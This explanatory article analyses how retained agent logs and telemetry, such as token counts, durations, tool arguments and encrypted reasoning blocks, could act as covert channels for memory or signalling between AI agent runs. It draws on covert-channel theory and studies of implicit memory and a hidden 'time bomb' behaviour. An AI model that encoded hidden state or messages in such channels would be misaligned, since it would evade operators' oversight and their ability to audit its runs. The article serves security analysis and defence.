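# Retained log metadata as a covert memory or signalling channel for AI agents

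## What is a covert channel, and why might an agent's logs contain one?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a loop of ordinary software. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the task ends. Companies that run agents keep records of all this, and the records often last longer than everything else about the run. For example, Copilot, the coding agent of the software-hosting company GitHub, works in what GitHub describes as an ephemeral development environment, a temporary machine of its own. The session log shows which tools the agent used, how long the session ran and how many tokens it consumed (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge by them). GitHub also keeps an audit log for its enterprise customers, which includes agent activity, and holds the events for 180 days.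 Every change that the agent commits to a project's code carries a permanent link to the session logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

Because the records remain after the workspace is gone, an agent might be able to leave information in them for a later run to find, or use them to signal another agent, without the people who keep the records intending it. Security researchers have studied paths like this, called covert channels, since the early 1970s. A covert channel carries information in violation of a system's security policy. The older literature, which includes a bill among its first examples, is about operating systems and secret files rather than language models.

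The *agent runtime* is the software around the model that calls it, runs the tools, enforces limits and writes the records. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one. Each user session gets its own small virtual machine, and when the session ends the runtime shuts the machine down and sanitizes its memory, according to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*. A session can last at most eight hours, and AWS directs customers who want an agent to remember things for longer to a separate memory service.

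*Telemetry* means the traces, logs and measurements that a running system emits for its operators. A *trace* records one task across the system, and a *span* records one step of that task. If an agent fixes a bug by reading two files, calling the model three times and running the tests once, the trace might hold six spans, each with an identifier, a start time, a duration and perhaps a token count. *Retained metadata* means the data about a run, other than its prompts and outputs, that someone keeps after the run ends. In Copilot, for example, session length and token usage are metadata, while the agent's reasoning, which the session logs also display, is content.

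### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who wants to run a program, the service, that belongs to somebody else and must give it confidential data for it to be useful. If the service does the job badly, the customer at least has the bad output as grounds for complaint. But the service might also pass the data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign. Confinement means running an arbitrary program so that it cannot transmit anything to anyone except its caller.

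Some of the leaks Lampson listed are crude. The service may store the data until its owner calls, write it to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message. Others use things people don't normally think of as communication. A program can hold a file open or release it, and another program can check which. A program can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another running alongside can measure the slowdown. The load signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding will get information through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect is not zero.

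His first requirement was that a confined program be memoryless, unable to preserve information inside itself from one call to the next. He thought this easy to enforce. Wiping an agent between runs enforces much the same requirement, but it clears only what the agent holds inside itself. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, had a commercial coding agent list all 143 tools available to it in one session and sort their effects into ten classes. Six of the ten leave something behind that survives a full reset of the agent's context (the text in front of it): committing code, changing an outside service, publishing, sending a message, scheduling a future run and starting another agent. Removing the tools that reach the network closed none of the six. This was one session, and the agent classified the tools from their own descriptions, so the figures are more an illustration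 than a measurement. Telemetry is absent from the inventory because the inventory covers only tools that an agent chooses to call, and the runtime writes its records whatever the agent chooses.

Lampson observed that a memoryless program that never calls any other program is safely confined, but that this rule is quite impractical. Even reading a file or waiting for a turn on the processor involves the supervisor, roughly what people now call the operating system. So the customer has to trust the supervisor, and whoever writes it has to find every way a confined program could pass information through it. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity. An agent runtime has a role like the supervisor's. Operators trust it, and part of its job is to record what the agent did.

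Lampson's bill example is the most directly relevant to logs. The service's owner has to get a copy of the customer's bill, so the service can encode the customer's data in it. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. He gave no derivation for the figure. It would be a mistake to apply it to agents without checking, because a trace with a span for every step contains many more numbers than one bill.

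The drastic measure is *masking*, in which the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into such a channel. If the channel is the bill, the customer sets the amount. Lampson admitted that this sounds absurd, but the service can refuse the job, and companies often buy things this way. The vendor publishes its rates, and the customer works out the total and sends a purchase order. If the channel is something like machine load, the supervisor has to make the program behave as the caller specified, perhaps by slowing it down or generating pointless disk traffic. Lampson warned that this could take a lot of resources. A customer who can accept some leakage might instead limit the channel's *capacity*, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably.

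Masking doesn't suit agents well. To mask a token count, the operator would have to fix it before the run, but operators keep token counts because they don't know them in advance. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes the same difficulty with the bill a service sends its customer. If the customer can't generate the bill herself and can only check that the amount looks plausible, she can't mask the channel without giving up the service. She can only put an upper bound on the leak by multiplying the channel's estimated capacity by the number of messages that pass through it.

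### What makes a channel covert

Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, classed files and locks as storage channels, and reserved "covert" for things not meant to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on system load. Later writers used the word more broadly. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer noted the departure from Lampson and applied "covert" to both storage and timing channels. By 1999 this was normal usage, as Millen noted in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*.

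In a *storage channel*, the sender changes a stored value that the receiver can observe. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (US National Computer Security Center, 1993) gives an example from Unix, which refuses to delete a directory that contains files. A program with access to secrets can put a file in a directory or take it out, and a program without that access can then try to delete the directory. The second program receives one bit from whether it gets an error, without reading a forbidden file.

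A *timing channel* carries information in when something happens or how long it takes. The National Computer Security Center distinguished timing channels from storage channels only for consistency with its rating criteria, and saw no fundamental difference between them in theory. For example, how long an agent takes over a step is timing information, but once the runtime writes the duration into a span, it is a stored number that someone can read months later without having timed the step.

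A *side channel* is an unintended leak that needs no cooperating sender. Someone who sees only that a session ran for seven hours can guess that the task was hard, though the agent did nothing to tell them. *Steganography*, a form of information hiding, does have a sender, but the parties are allowed to communicate, and the sender hides forbidden content inside permitted content. Millen gives the usual example of a picture with a message in the low-order bits of its pixels. An agent that hid a message in the wording of its answer would be using steganography, whereas one that encoded the message in the length of its session would be using a covert channel.

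Charges are hard to place on either side of this distinction, since a bill is a permitted message about money. This is one reason to prefer a definition that doesn't depend on what a value is for. The 1993 guide lists four earlier definitions, then adds a fifth based on the security policy that an operating system implements. Under this definition, a path by which two subjects (users, or programs acting for them) could communicate in the real system is covert if and only if the policy forbids any communication between them. The policy must be nondiscretionary, meaning that the system imposes it on everyone and users cannot waive it. Where users can grant access as they please, a malicious program acting for one of them can simply give the data away, so there is little point in asking whether it might also do so covertly.

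On this definition, whether a path is a covert channel depends on the security policy. If the policy keeps two programs wholly apart, any signal between them is covert, but if it lets messages flow from less secret levels to more secret ones, a signal in that direction may be allowed. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working as it should, rather than the result of a bug. The paper also points out that an installation where every user has clearance for everything can ignore its covert channels, because a malicious user there could read the data directly.

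*Policies and Channels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, calls the policy-violation definition "too broad to be useful" and prefers one based on system resources that nobody designed for communication between subjects. The objection has some merit, since Gligor's guide acknowledges that its definition does not separate a covert channel from a plain implementation flaw. But the narrower definition is less convenient for logs. It covers token counts but may exclude charges and descriptive labels, which are meant to inform people and which an agent could also misuse. Limiting the inquiry to retained metadata also removes most of the broader definition's excess breadth.

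Whether a channel is covert depends on the rules about who may tell what to whom. For agents, one such rule is *no state between runs*: a run starts with what the operator gives it, and with nothing that an earlier run left behind on its own account. A customer who turns on AWS's memory service has permitted a later run to learn what the service stores from an earlier one. Another rule is *no unrecorded messages between agents*: agents may exchange messages only where the operator records them as messages. A signal in the logs breaks this rule even though the operator has recorded the value, because it isn't recorded as a message. Both rules must bind regardless of what the agent prefers. An operator who has adopted neither has, strictly speaking, no covert channel of this kind, however much passes through the logs.

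The National Computer Security Center treats covert channels as equally relevant to secrecy and to integrity, which means protecting trusted processes from untrusted input. In its example, an accounts-payable program contains hidden malicious code that picks up a covert signal from an untrusted user and prints cheques that it shouldn't. Integrity may be the more natural worry for agents too, because a later run could act on something that the operator never gave it and never saw.

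### Write path, read path and shared code

Kemmerer gave minimum criteria for a storage channel. Both processes must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, the sender must be able to make the attribute change, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and there must be some way to start the exchange and keep its steps in order. Gligor (1993) represents a channel more compactly, as a variable, the operations that alter it and the operations that view it. For agents and their logs, the same idea gives three conditions, all of which a channel must meet.

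A covert channel requires a *write path*, a way for the agent's behaviour to change a value that someone retains. The agent has some influence over the token count, because a longer answer raises it, but it probably can't influence an identifier that the runtime draws at random.

The channel also needs a *read path*, by which a later run or another agent observes the value. A retained log that only an accountant opens doesn't have one. GitHub's customers can now send agents' prompts, responses and tool calls to outside log collectors, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026), and an agent whose job includes searching such a collector can read what is in it. Retained records are also easier to exploit than the channels in the older literature. Millen thought covert channels were hard to exploit partly because the sender and receiver had to run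 at the same time, which isn't necessary with a log that keeps its entries for 180 days.

An agent that leaves notes for its own later run counts here as using a covert channel because, under the rule against keeping state between runs, each run is a separate protection domain. Without that rule, the notes would seem not to qualify. Kemmerer set aside channels between processes in the same domain, and held that a process that can sense only its own changes has no channel.

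Finally, both ends need a *shared code*, so that the value means the same thing to the writer and the reader. The classical literature hardly discusses this as an obstacle, because in its scenarios one attacker plants both programs, or the sender and receiver settle the code "by prior agreement", as the 1993 guide has it. Nobody need have planted anything in an agent, but Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents can manage without an explicit agreement by relying on Schelling points, the obvious choices that parties converge on without conferring. Such common ground can also settle *which* fact to send, without using any of the channel's capacity. An ordinary program has no reason to leak a customer's credit score rather than some arbitrary fragment of the file, whereas a strategic agent can pick the most damaging fact and use the whole channel to send it, which takes only one bit if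 the fact is a yes or a no.

On Schroeder de Witt's account, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if we also know that the sender is not strategic, that the parties lack the common ground to single out a harmful fact, or that the remaining capacity is too small to carry even the most harmful one. This argument is theoretical rather than experimental. The studies it cites find that language models converge on shared conventions in coordination games, but the preliminary work on whether independent agents can settle on compatible hidden schemes suggests that this depends on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. An agent wiped after every run gets very little repeated interaction, but two runs of the same model start from identical weights, so they have a good deal in common before either has written anything.

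## Which logged fields can an agent influence?

An agent can influence some logged fields more than others. The runtime sets some values without any input from the agent. The agent writes others word for word, and some change as a by-product of how it works.

### Identifiers

When a task passes through several programs, each needs to know which trace the task belongs to. *Trace Context*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines two HTTP headers (labels sent with a web request) that carry this information. W3C published this version in November 2021 as a Recommendation, its term for a standard it endorses for wide use.

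The `traceparent` header has four fixed-width parts. It starts with an 8-bit version number, followed by a 128-bit trace ID that stays the same through the whole task. Next is a 64-bit parent ID, which some systems call the span ID, that identifies the step that made the request. The last 8 bits are flags. Only one is defined so far, and it shows whether the caller may have recorded the trace. Software must set the other seven to zero.

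The `tracestate` header is much less restricted. It carries vendor-specific tracing data in up to 32 entries, whose keys and values can each be up to 256 characters long, so a full list would exceed 16,000 characters. The values are opaque, so a vendor passes along text that only another vendor can interpret. W3C asks vendors to pass on at least 512 characters. If they have to shorten the list, they drop whole entries, starting with those over 128 characters. Even 512 characters can hold about 3,300 bits, some 26 times as many as the trace ID.

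These widths show how much a field can hold, not how much an agent can write to it. Normally a tracing library in the runtime generates the identifiers, and the model can't influence them. But an agent that can run its own code can also send web requests with any headers it chooses. Under W3C's rules, a service that receives a `traceparent` header must send one with its own requests, and it may keep the value it received. So the trace ID is outside the agent's control only when the runtime makes the request or the receiving service starts a new trace instead of reusing the ID it received.

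### What a span contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, lists the fields for a single model call in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Only the type of operation and the provider's name are always required. The conversation ID, the requested model and the type of error are required when they apply. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the response ID, the reason the model stopped, the request settings and the number of input and output tokens, with separate counts for tokens that the provider wrote to a cache or read from one. Recording the text of prompts and responses is opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that this text probably contains sensitive information.

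There is no field for price in this list. The provider, or the operator's billing system, works out the charge from the token counts.

In April 2026 the conventions still had the status "Development", although a few fields borrowed from elsewhere, such as the error type, were already stable. OpenTelemetry also tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier not to switch to the newer fields by default. Two runtimes that follow OpenTelemetry may therefore log different fields, so an operator has to check what a particular installation emits.

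The conventions specify each field's type but not its size. A token count is a whole number, and a string might be one word or a paragraph. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the error type should be a "low-cardinality" identifier, meaning one with few distinct values, such as `timeout`. This is probably meant more to make errors easy to count than to improve security, but it also limits what an agent could communicate by choosing how to fail.

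OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which had the same status in April 2026, add the agent's name, ID, version and a free-form description. The application supplies the name and description, so in a simple deployment a developer wrote them before the run began. But some agents can start other agents, and if the runtime lets an agent name and describe the ones it starts, these fields hold text the first agent wrote.

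### A record from a coding agent

*Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on a Windows machine in August 2026. Holmwood sent the agent's telemetry to his own receiver and turned on more logging options than the setup instructions suggest, so a default installation may record less. He then asked the agent to run one command.

The record of that step has a session ID, a prompt ID, a timestamp to the millisecond and a sequence number. It also has the tool's name, an ID for the call, a success flag, the duration (373 milliseconds), and the sizes of the tool's input (128 bytes) and output (0 bytes). It includes the whole command and a short description, "Write the run marker file for this capture".

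The model picked the tool and wrote the command and the description. The runtime measured the duration and the byte counts. The call ID came with the provider's response, and presumably the provider's servers generated it rather than the model. Strictly speaking, the command is content rather than metadata, because it is model output. But it is stored in the same record as those runtime measurements, so an operator who keeps "the telemetry" may well keep it too.

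Some logged values come from another party. Claude Code can use tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting outside tools to an agent. Holmwood built an MCP server whose only tool did nothing and reported success, and the telemetry recorded a success. The server supplies the tool's name and output, so the operator is relying on what the server reports. A coding agent could easily write an MCP server itself, and if the runtime connected to it, the agent would control fields that seem to come from someone else.

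The telemetry was also incomplete. In one run, Holmwood counted 26 programs that Claude Code had started on its own initiative, including many git commands, with no matching telemetry. The operating system's log did show them, but that log is very noisy and recorded around 900 events for a session with a single tool call. Holmwood also found several ways the telemetry and the machine's activity could disagree. Keeping both logs lets an operator check the agent better, but it also retains many more values that the agent can influence.

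### Who sets what

The table below sorts the fields by who sets them. It is based on the definitions and Holmwood's record, not on tests of what agents can control.

| Who sets the value | Value | Form | How the agent can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime alone | Trace ID and span ID | 128 bits and 64 bits | Normally not at all, unless it sends its own web requests |
| Runtime or provider alone | Session, conversation, response and call IDs | Text | It can't choose them, though more calls produce more IDs |
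| Runtime alone | Requested model, temperature, output limit | Text or numbers | Not at all, unless it configures other agents |
| Agent directly | Tool name | One of the available tools | It picks the tool |
| Agent directly | Tool arguments and descriptions | Mostly free text | It writes them |
| Agent directly, if it runs its own code | Error text | Text | It can write code that fails with a chosen message |
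| Agent directly, if the runtime allows it | Labels, such as names and descriptions of helper agents | Free text | It writes them |
| Agent indirectly | Number and order of steps | Sequence numbers and links between spans | It splits the work up differently |
| Agent indirectly | Input and result sizes | Bytes | It sends or requests more data |
| Agent indirectly | Durations and timestamps | Often milliseconds | It chooses slower or faster work |
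| Agent indirectly | Token usage | Whole numbers | It reasons or writes more |
| Agent indirectly | Reason for stopping | A few short values | It finishes, calls a tool or runs into a limit |
| Agent indirectly | Charge | Money | It uses more tokens or paid services |

Fields that the agent sets directly can hold the most data, but operators can often do without them. For example, OpenTelemetry leaves out message text by default. Fields that the agent influences indirectly, such as token counts and durations, hold less data, and the agent controls them less precisely, since a duration also depends on the network and on how busy the machine is. These fields are harder to remove because operators need token counts for billing and durations to find out what is slow.

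Several of the indirect fields also vary together. Providers don't show customers a model's hidden reasoning, which is the working it does before it answers. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) found that the amount of hidden reasoning affected the size of the stored data, the token count and the response time, clearly enough to reveal a secret that the model had been told to withhold. This is good evidence that what a model thinks about can change values that the runtime records. But these aren't three separate channels, because all of them mostly measure how long the model reasoned.

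### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's shared resource matrix is a systematic way to search for covert channels. In the National Computer Security Center's description, the analyst uses the trusted software's specification, manual or source code to list every operation it offers as the rows of a matrix. The columns are the values that the operations can show or change, and each cell records whether the operation reads the value, modifies it or does both. Values that can't be viewed or altered separately share a column.

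The analyst then fills in the indirect reads. If an operation reads one value, and the system calculated that value from another, the operation has read something about the other value too. (The formal name for this step is transitive closure.)

A column can carry a message only if it contains both a read and a modification. The analyst looks at each such column and gives the path one of four labels:

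- L, if the two parties already have a legal channel between them.
- N, if nobody could get useful information from it.
- S, if the sender and the receiver are the same process.
- P, if it is a potential covert channel.

Last, the analyst tries to work out how someone would actually use each of the paths marked P.

The small matrix below describes an imaginary agent runtime. The runtime gives every run a new random trace ID, has a tool for searching the logs of earlier runs, and shows each new run how much of the month's budget is left. A separate billing system stores the charges. "Alters" and "views" stand for Kemmerer's modifications and reads.

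| Operation | Trace ID | Tool name and arguments | Number of steps | Output tokens | Duration | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a run | alters | | | | | |
| Call the model | | | alters | alters | alters | alters |
| Run an ordinary tool | | alters | alters | | alters | |
| Search earlier logs | views | alters, views | alters, views | views | alters, views | |
| Tell the agent its remaining budget | | | | views indirectly | | views |

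Searching the logs is itself a tool call, which is why that row both alters and views some of the values.

All six columns have an "alters" entry and a "views" entry. The trace ID is marked N because the runtime generates it at random, so it carries no message from an earlier run to a later one. The other five are marked P under a rule against keeping state between runs. If the operator had authorised each run to pass information to later runs through the log, the columns that the search tool exposes would be marked L.

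An analyst would be most likely to miss the indirect entry. The new run doesn't see a token count, but it can infer something about how much earlier runs wrote from the remaining budget, because the budget depends on the charges so far and the charges depend on the tokens. This path would remain even if the operator removed the log search.

A matrix is only as accurate as the system description it is based on. In an example the Center gives from Xenix, a version of Unix, analysts used the reference manuals to fill in a matrix for three internal values of the file system, then compared it with an automated analysis of the source code. Working from the manuals, they had missed about half of the relevant operations for one value and a third for another. The matrix above is based on public conventions and an imaginary runtime, so a matrix for a real runtime would almost certainly need more rows.

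Logging code deserves particular attention. The National Computer Security Center reports that in a thorough study of SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, much of the code had no counterpart in the formal specification. This included the code for auditing, debugging and performance monitoring, which people had considered irrelevant to the security policy even though its variables could provide storage channels. Analysing an agent runtime without treating its telemetry as part of the system would repeat this mistake.

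### Noninterference

A matrix can reveal channels, but it can't easily show that none are left. To show that, researchers use a stricter property called *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982.

Suppose that X and Y are two users of the same machine. Let *w* be any sequence of inputs to the machine that ends with an input from Y, and let Y(*w*) be the output that Y gets in response to that last input. Now delete all of X's inputs from the sequence and call what remains *w*/X. Then X does not interfere with Y if, for every possible *w*,

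Y(*w*) = Y(*w*/X).

For example, X could be an agent run on Monday and Y a run on Tuesday. If erasing everything Monday's run did would not change what Tuesday's run sees, whatever else happened, then Monday's run can't have passed any information to Tuesday's run. The definition covers all of Y's later outputs, not just the next one, which matters for logs because a value might go unread for months.

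The unwinding theorem, which Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984, lets us check one input at a time instead of every possible history, which would be impossible. Two states of the machine are equivalent for Y if Y could never tell them apart, now or after any further inputs. X does not interfere with Y if and only if each input from X leaves the machine in a state that is equivalent, for Y, to the state before. To use the theorem, we must be able to say which states are equivalent.

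That is still difficult for a large system. The National Computer Security Center pointed out in 1993 that the method needs a formal specification or the source code. It added that analysing a system of significant size by hand may be impractical, and that no automated tools could handle one. Better tools would help, but the Center also called the method "optimistic" because it tries to prove that there is no interference at all. It thought the method was better suited to showing that processes are isolated than to analysing parts with many shared variables.

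An agent runtime has many shared variables, including the log, the budget and any limit on the number of requests. The provider's cache could be another. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a count of input tokens read from a cache. If two runs start with the same text and share a cache, the earlier run can change this count for the later one. This is interference even if the later run never sees the log, as long as the count or the faster response reaches it some other way.

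Language models create two further problems. The definition assumes that the same inputs always give the same output, but a model's output is usually partly random, so a proof would have to compare probabilities instead. Also, an operator who rents a model from a provider can't inspect part of the system. It seems more realistic to prove noninterference for a small part of the runtime, such as the code that assembles the prompt for a new run, than for all of it.

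### Potential and real channels

Methods that examine only specifications or code tend to flag too many information flows. In the analysis of SCOMP, 68 information-flow formulas could not be proved safe, but only 14 of these flows caused covert channels. In another case, a tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about 20 lines, and all but one were false alarms.

Even a flow that would break the policy may be impossible to use. The National Computer Security Center calls a channel "potential" if the analysis finds it, and "real" only if it can carry information in some scenario while the system runs. Often the condition that a flow depends on never becomes true. In Unix, for example, reading and writing a file use the same internal function. Some of the flows through this function occur only in write mode, so a program that is reading a file can't use them, even though they appear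 in the analysis of the code it calls.

Suppose an agent runtime includes a tool for searching earlier logs, but the operator's settings always restrict the results to the current run. The code contains a path from the duration of one run's steps to a later run, so the matrix will show a channel. The channel is only potential while the restriction works, because the later run can't read the value. But only the restriction blocks the channel, so an operator who relaxes it would make the channel real without changing any code.

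The same tool without the restriction provides a usable channel if the runtime logs tool arguments in full. One run can write a plain-language sentence in a command's description, as Claude Code routinely does, and a later run can search for that sentence and read it. This doesn't show that any agent has used the channel to send a message.

### Text that the filters never checked

Operators often check what an agent says before letting anyone see it. *Trace-Channel Leakage* (2026) looks at what happens when the checks cover only the final answer, while the runtime also keeps the model's reasoning in a log, a trace store or the context for later steps. The paper calls such a destination a sink. (The "trace" in its title is the model's written reasoning, and not the record of a task that the word means in telemetry.)

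The study used ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The researchers trained models on canaries, made-up text that is easy to recognise if it reappears, and then looked for them where the system keeps raw output. On one type of probe, a detailed log retained canary text 93.3% of the time.

The model may have written canaries in its reasoning only because its training examples put them there. To test this, the researchers trained a control model on examples with no canaries in the reasoning. Canary text still appeared there on 26.7% of probes. So the training examples seem to explain much of the effect but not all, and a model can move memorised text into its reasoning without having seen it there. The number of probes may have been quite small, since the two percentages match 14 out of 15 and 4 out of 15.

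The researchers also tested open models from the R1-Distill-Qwen family with 136 probes based on well-known public-domain texts. They found what they call non-trivial overlap between these texts and the models' reasoning, separate from any overlap in the answers. Auditing only the answers would therefore have underestimated how much the models reproduced.

The study shows that filtering the answer does not protect the log, even when the log belongs to the same operator and is one step away. It did not involve covert messages, which the models had no reason to send, and it did not test whether another run could pick up the text.

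### State that operators store but cannot read

Until recently, many operators also kept text they couldn't check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning from customers, partly so that competitors can't train on it. But a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, and storing it for every conversation would burden the provider. So the providers encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer. The customer's software stores it and returns it with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model.

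In 2026, Green noticed that the providers accepted these blocks in sessions other than the ones they came from, even under a different account, though altering a block caused an error. He concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all users. He reported this to OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither treated it as a serious vulnerability.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) took the idea much further in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. In tests in early July 2026, they found that blocks from all three providers worked across sessions and users, and in many cases across different models from the same provider. This let them recover the hidden reasoning as readable text. They had no originals to compare it with, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens that the provider reported. In a summary for the security company Snyk, Panfilov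 and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers. The matching lengths would be hard to explain if the models had made the text up, though they don't prove that every word is right.

The researchers then collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The sessions contained 315,320 encrypted blocks. Only 0.3% of the blocks held private information, but because each session has so many, 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one sensitive item. The recovered items included 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In sessions from real users, 64 of the recovered items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

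Some of these leaks happened when users asked the agent to remove private details from a session before sharing it. The model would list the details in its hidden reasoning as it worked, so a user could check all the visible text and find nothing wrong. Users could not decrypt the reasoning blocks, so they could clean a session only by deleting them.

Panfilov and colleagues also showed that a block could carry an instruction into an unrelated session, where a model treated it as its own earlier reasoning and followed it. This has all the parts of a storage channel. The model's reasoning determines what goes into the block, another session can receive it, and the two sides need no special code because the message is in ordinary language. A block can also hold far more information than a token count. However, the researchers planted the instruction and moved the block themselves, so they demonstrated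 that the path existed but not that an agent would use it unprompted.

All the providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks stopped working. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the providers have largely fixed the problem by tying each block to the conversation and the model that produced it. Some deployments may no longer send blocks. *RECAST* (2026), an October paper on reconstructing models' reasoning from their answers, found none in the Claude Sonnet 5.5 deployment it tested.

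The researchers also proposed keeping the reasoning on the provider's servers and giving the customer only a random identifier for it. The operator's log would then hold a value that only the provider sets, instead of a long text that the model wrote and the operator can't read. The provider would need more storage and a more complicated service. Neither fix removes the reasoning blocks from existing logs, and the researchers advise treating any shared or retained session that still contains them as a possible leak of everything the model reasoned about.

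## Who could read a signal back out of the logs?

A log record can be memory for a model only if it is fed back to that model, however long it is kept. Suppose two companies keep the same records of their coding agents for 180 days. One uses the records only to check its monthly bill, while the other lets its agent search them whenever a build fails. Both agents leave token counts and durations behind, but only a later run at the second company can find out what an earlier run left.

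The read path probably differs more between operators than the other two conditions for a covert channel. Almost every run can change some retained value, and two runs of the same model may have enough in common to share a code. But a later run has access to the records only if the operator has connected it to them in some way, so whether a channel exists usually depends on the read path.

Sometimes a person passes information from the logs back to the agent. An accountant who notices high charges might lower the agent's spending limit, and if the next run can see the limit, it has some information about earlier runs. The limit carries very little information, though, because the accountant has reduced a month of records to a single number.

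### Implicit memory

A language model could hide information in its output and recover it when that output comes back as input. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) calls this *implicit memory*. It challenges the usual assumption that models are stateless, meaning that they keep nothing from a conversation once it ends unless other software stores the conversation and supplies it again. For example, someone might ask a model for a draft, then paste the draft into a new conversation a few days later and ask for a revision. Only the draft carries over to the new conversation, along with anything the model hid in it.

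This return of earlier output is called *reingestion*, and implicit memory can't work without it. In the experiments by Salem and colleagues, the model gets back the text itself. With logs, a later run may get only a trace of the output, such as its token count. Their results don't show that a model could use a token count in the same way, because a text holds much more information than a count and the model chooses every word of it.

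A model can only add to this kind of memory. It can copy the old state from its input into a new answer and add to it, but it can't change an answer it has already given, and the user might paste in either the old answer or the new one. In the simplest demonstration, the model adds one hidden mark to every answer and copies any marks it finds in the input. The number of marks is only a minimum for the number of earlier exchanges, because a user who pastes in an old draft brings back an old count.

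A larger demonstration tracks eight yes-or-no facts. Let *s* be the set of facts that the input already marks as true, and *x* the set that the model infers from the current message. The model should then write out the combined set,

*s*′ = *s* ∪ *x*,

so a fact can change from no to yes but never back. An agent that left state in a log would face a similar limit, because it can't take back the duration of a finished step. However, log entries normally have timestamps, so a later run could at least tell which entry was the newest. A model that receives a pasted draft often can't.

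Salem and colleagues call implicit memory *induced* if somebody builds it in, either by writing secret instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives the model) or by fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples). They call it *organic* if it arises without anyone building it in. They suggest that a capable model might develop organic memory where people keep giving it its own earlier work, because carrying some notes forward would help it stay consistent. They present this as a hypothesis about future models and write, "We do not claim this occurs in today's models".

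They did demonstrate a *time bomb*, a hidden behaviour that starts only after a series of interactions. The model checked for eight signs that a business was in financial trouble, such as a tax lien or missed wages, and kept track of them through its own answers. Once all eight had appeared, it recommended a made-up cryptocurrency.

When the instructions were only in the system prompt, models that answered without reasoning first got the combined set exactly right in 27% to 31% of tests, and reasoning models did so in 52% to 81%. The six models that Salem and colleagues fine-tuned got it right in 89% to 91% of tests, even though they were small (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), and they seemed no worse at ordinary tasks.

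These figures are for a single step, in which the researchers put a randomly chosen state into the input and checked the output. Errors would build up over a longer chain. If each step independently succeeded 81% of the time, the state would pass through eight steps without error about 19% of the time (0.81⁸ ≈ 0.19). At 91%, it would do so about 47% of the time. These estimates are rough because a model that misses a sign once may detect it when it appears again.

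In all of these tests, people supplied the code, either in the prompt or through the training examples. So the results show that a model can carry state through reingested text once it has a code, but not whether it would invent one.

### Agents that query traces

Companies that sell observability software, which shows operators what their systems are doing, now sell it for agents to use as well. Pydantic, which makes Logfire, reports that it and other platforms have within a year shipped tools that let agents inspect traces, logs and prompts directly. LaunchDarkly documents a similar tool, which agents can use to search logs by date, find the slowest traces in the last hour or ask about a session by its ID.

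In *How to trace MCP server tool calls with OpenTelemetry and Elastic APM*, Elastic, a company that makes software for searching and analysing logs, connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to two MCP servers. The first had simple test tools and sent Elastic a span for each call, while the second let Claude search the stored spans. The user asked Claude to echo a greeting, add two numbers and run a slow operation with three steps, then asked in the same chat which tools had run in the last ten minutes and how long each had taken. Claude searched the spans and listed the tools, how long each had taken and whether it had succeeded.

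The slow operation takes longer if the caller asks for more steps. A model that chose the number of steps would therefore influence a duration it could later look up, giving it both a write path and a read path.

In this example, everything happened in one chat, so Claude learned nothing about an earlier run from the search. But the search was limited by a time range and by what the access key could read, not by the chat. One of Elastic's suggested follow-up questions covers every call in the last hour. A model in a new chat with the same key could presumably read spans from an earlier chat for as long as they existed, and it could be the same model that produced them.

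The open-source project observability-mcp offers agents twelve read-only tools, and according to its documentation, automatic approval policies can treat them all as safe. Approving them automatically is reasonable if the concern is that an agent might damage something, but it doesn't prevent a covert channel, because the receiving run only needs to read the logs.

The project's other precaution is more relevant. Its server filters and totals the data, so the agent gets "numbers instead of haystacks". According to Pydantic, this helps because models can take in only so much text and may perform worse as they approach the limit. Totals and averages also hide individual runs. If an agent learns only that forty runs took 90 seconds on average, it can't tell how long any one of them took. This protection disappears if the agent can narrow the filter to a single run, because the average is then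 that run's duration.

### Assistants that diagnose faults

Some agents read logs as their main job. *AIOps* (AI for IT operations) means using AI to detect and repair faults in computer systems. *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of language models to detect failures, find their causes and help fix them. The models work from logs, measurements and incident reports, among other data.

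A typical agent starts when an alert arrives, for instance because a website is returning too many errors. It queries the logs, metrics and traces over several rounds until it has a diagnosis, then recommends a repair to a human engineer or passes it to another agent to carry out.

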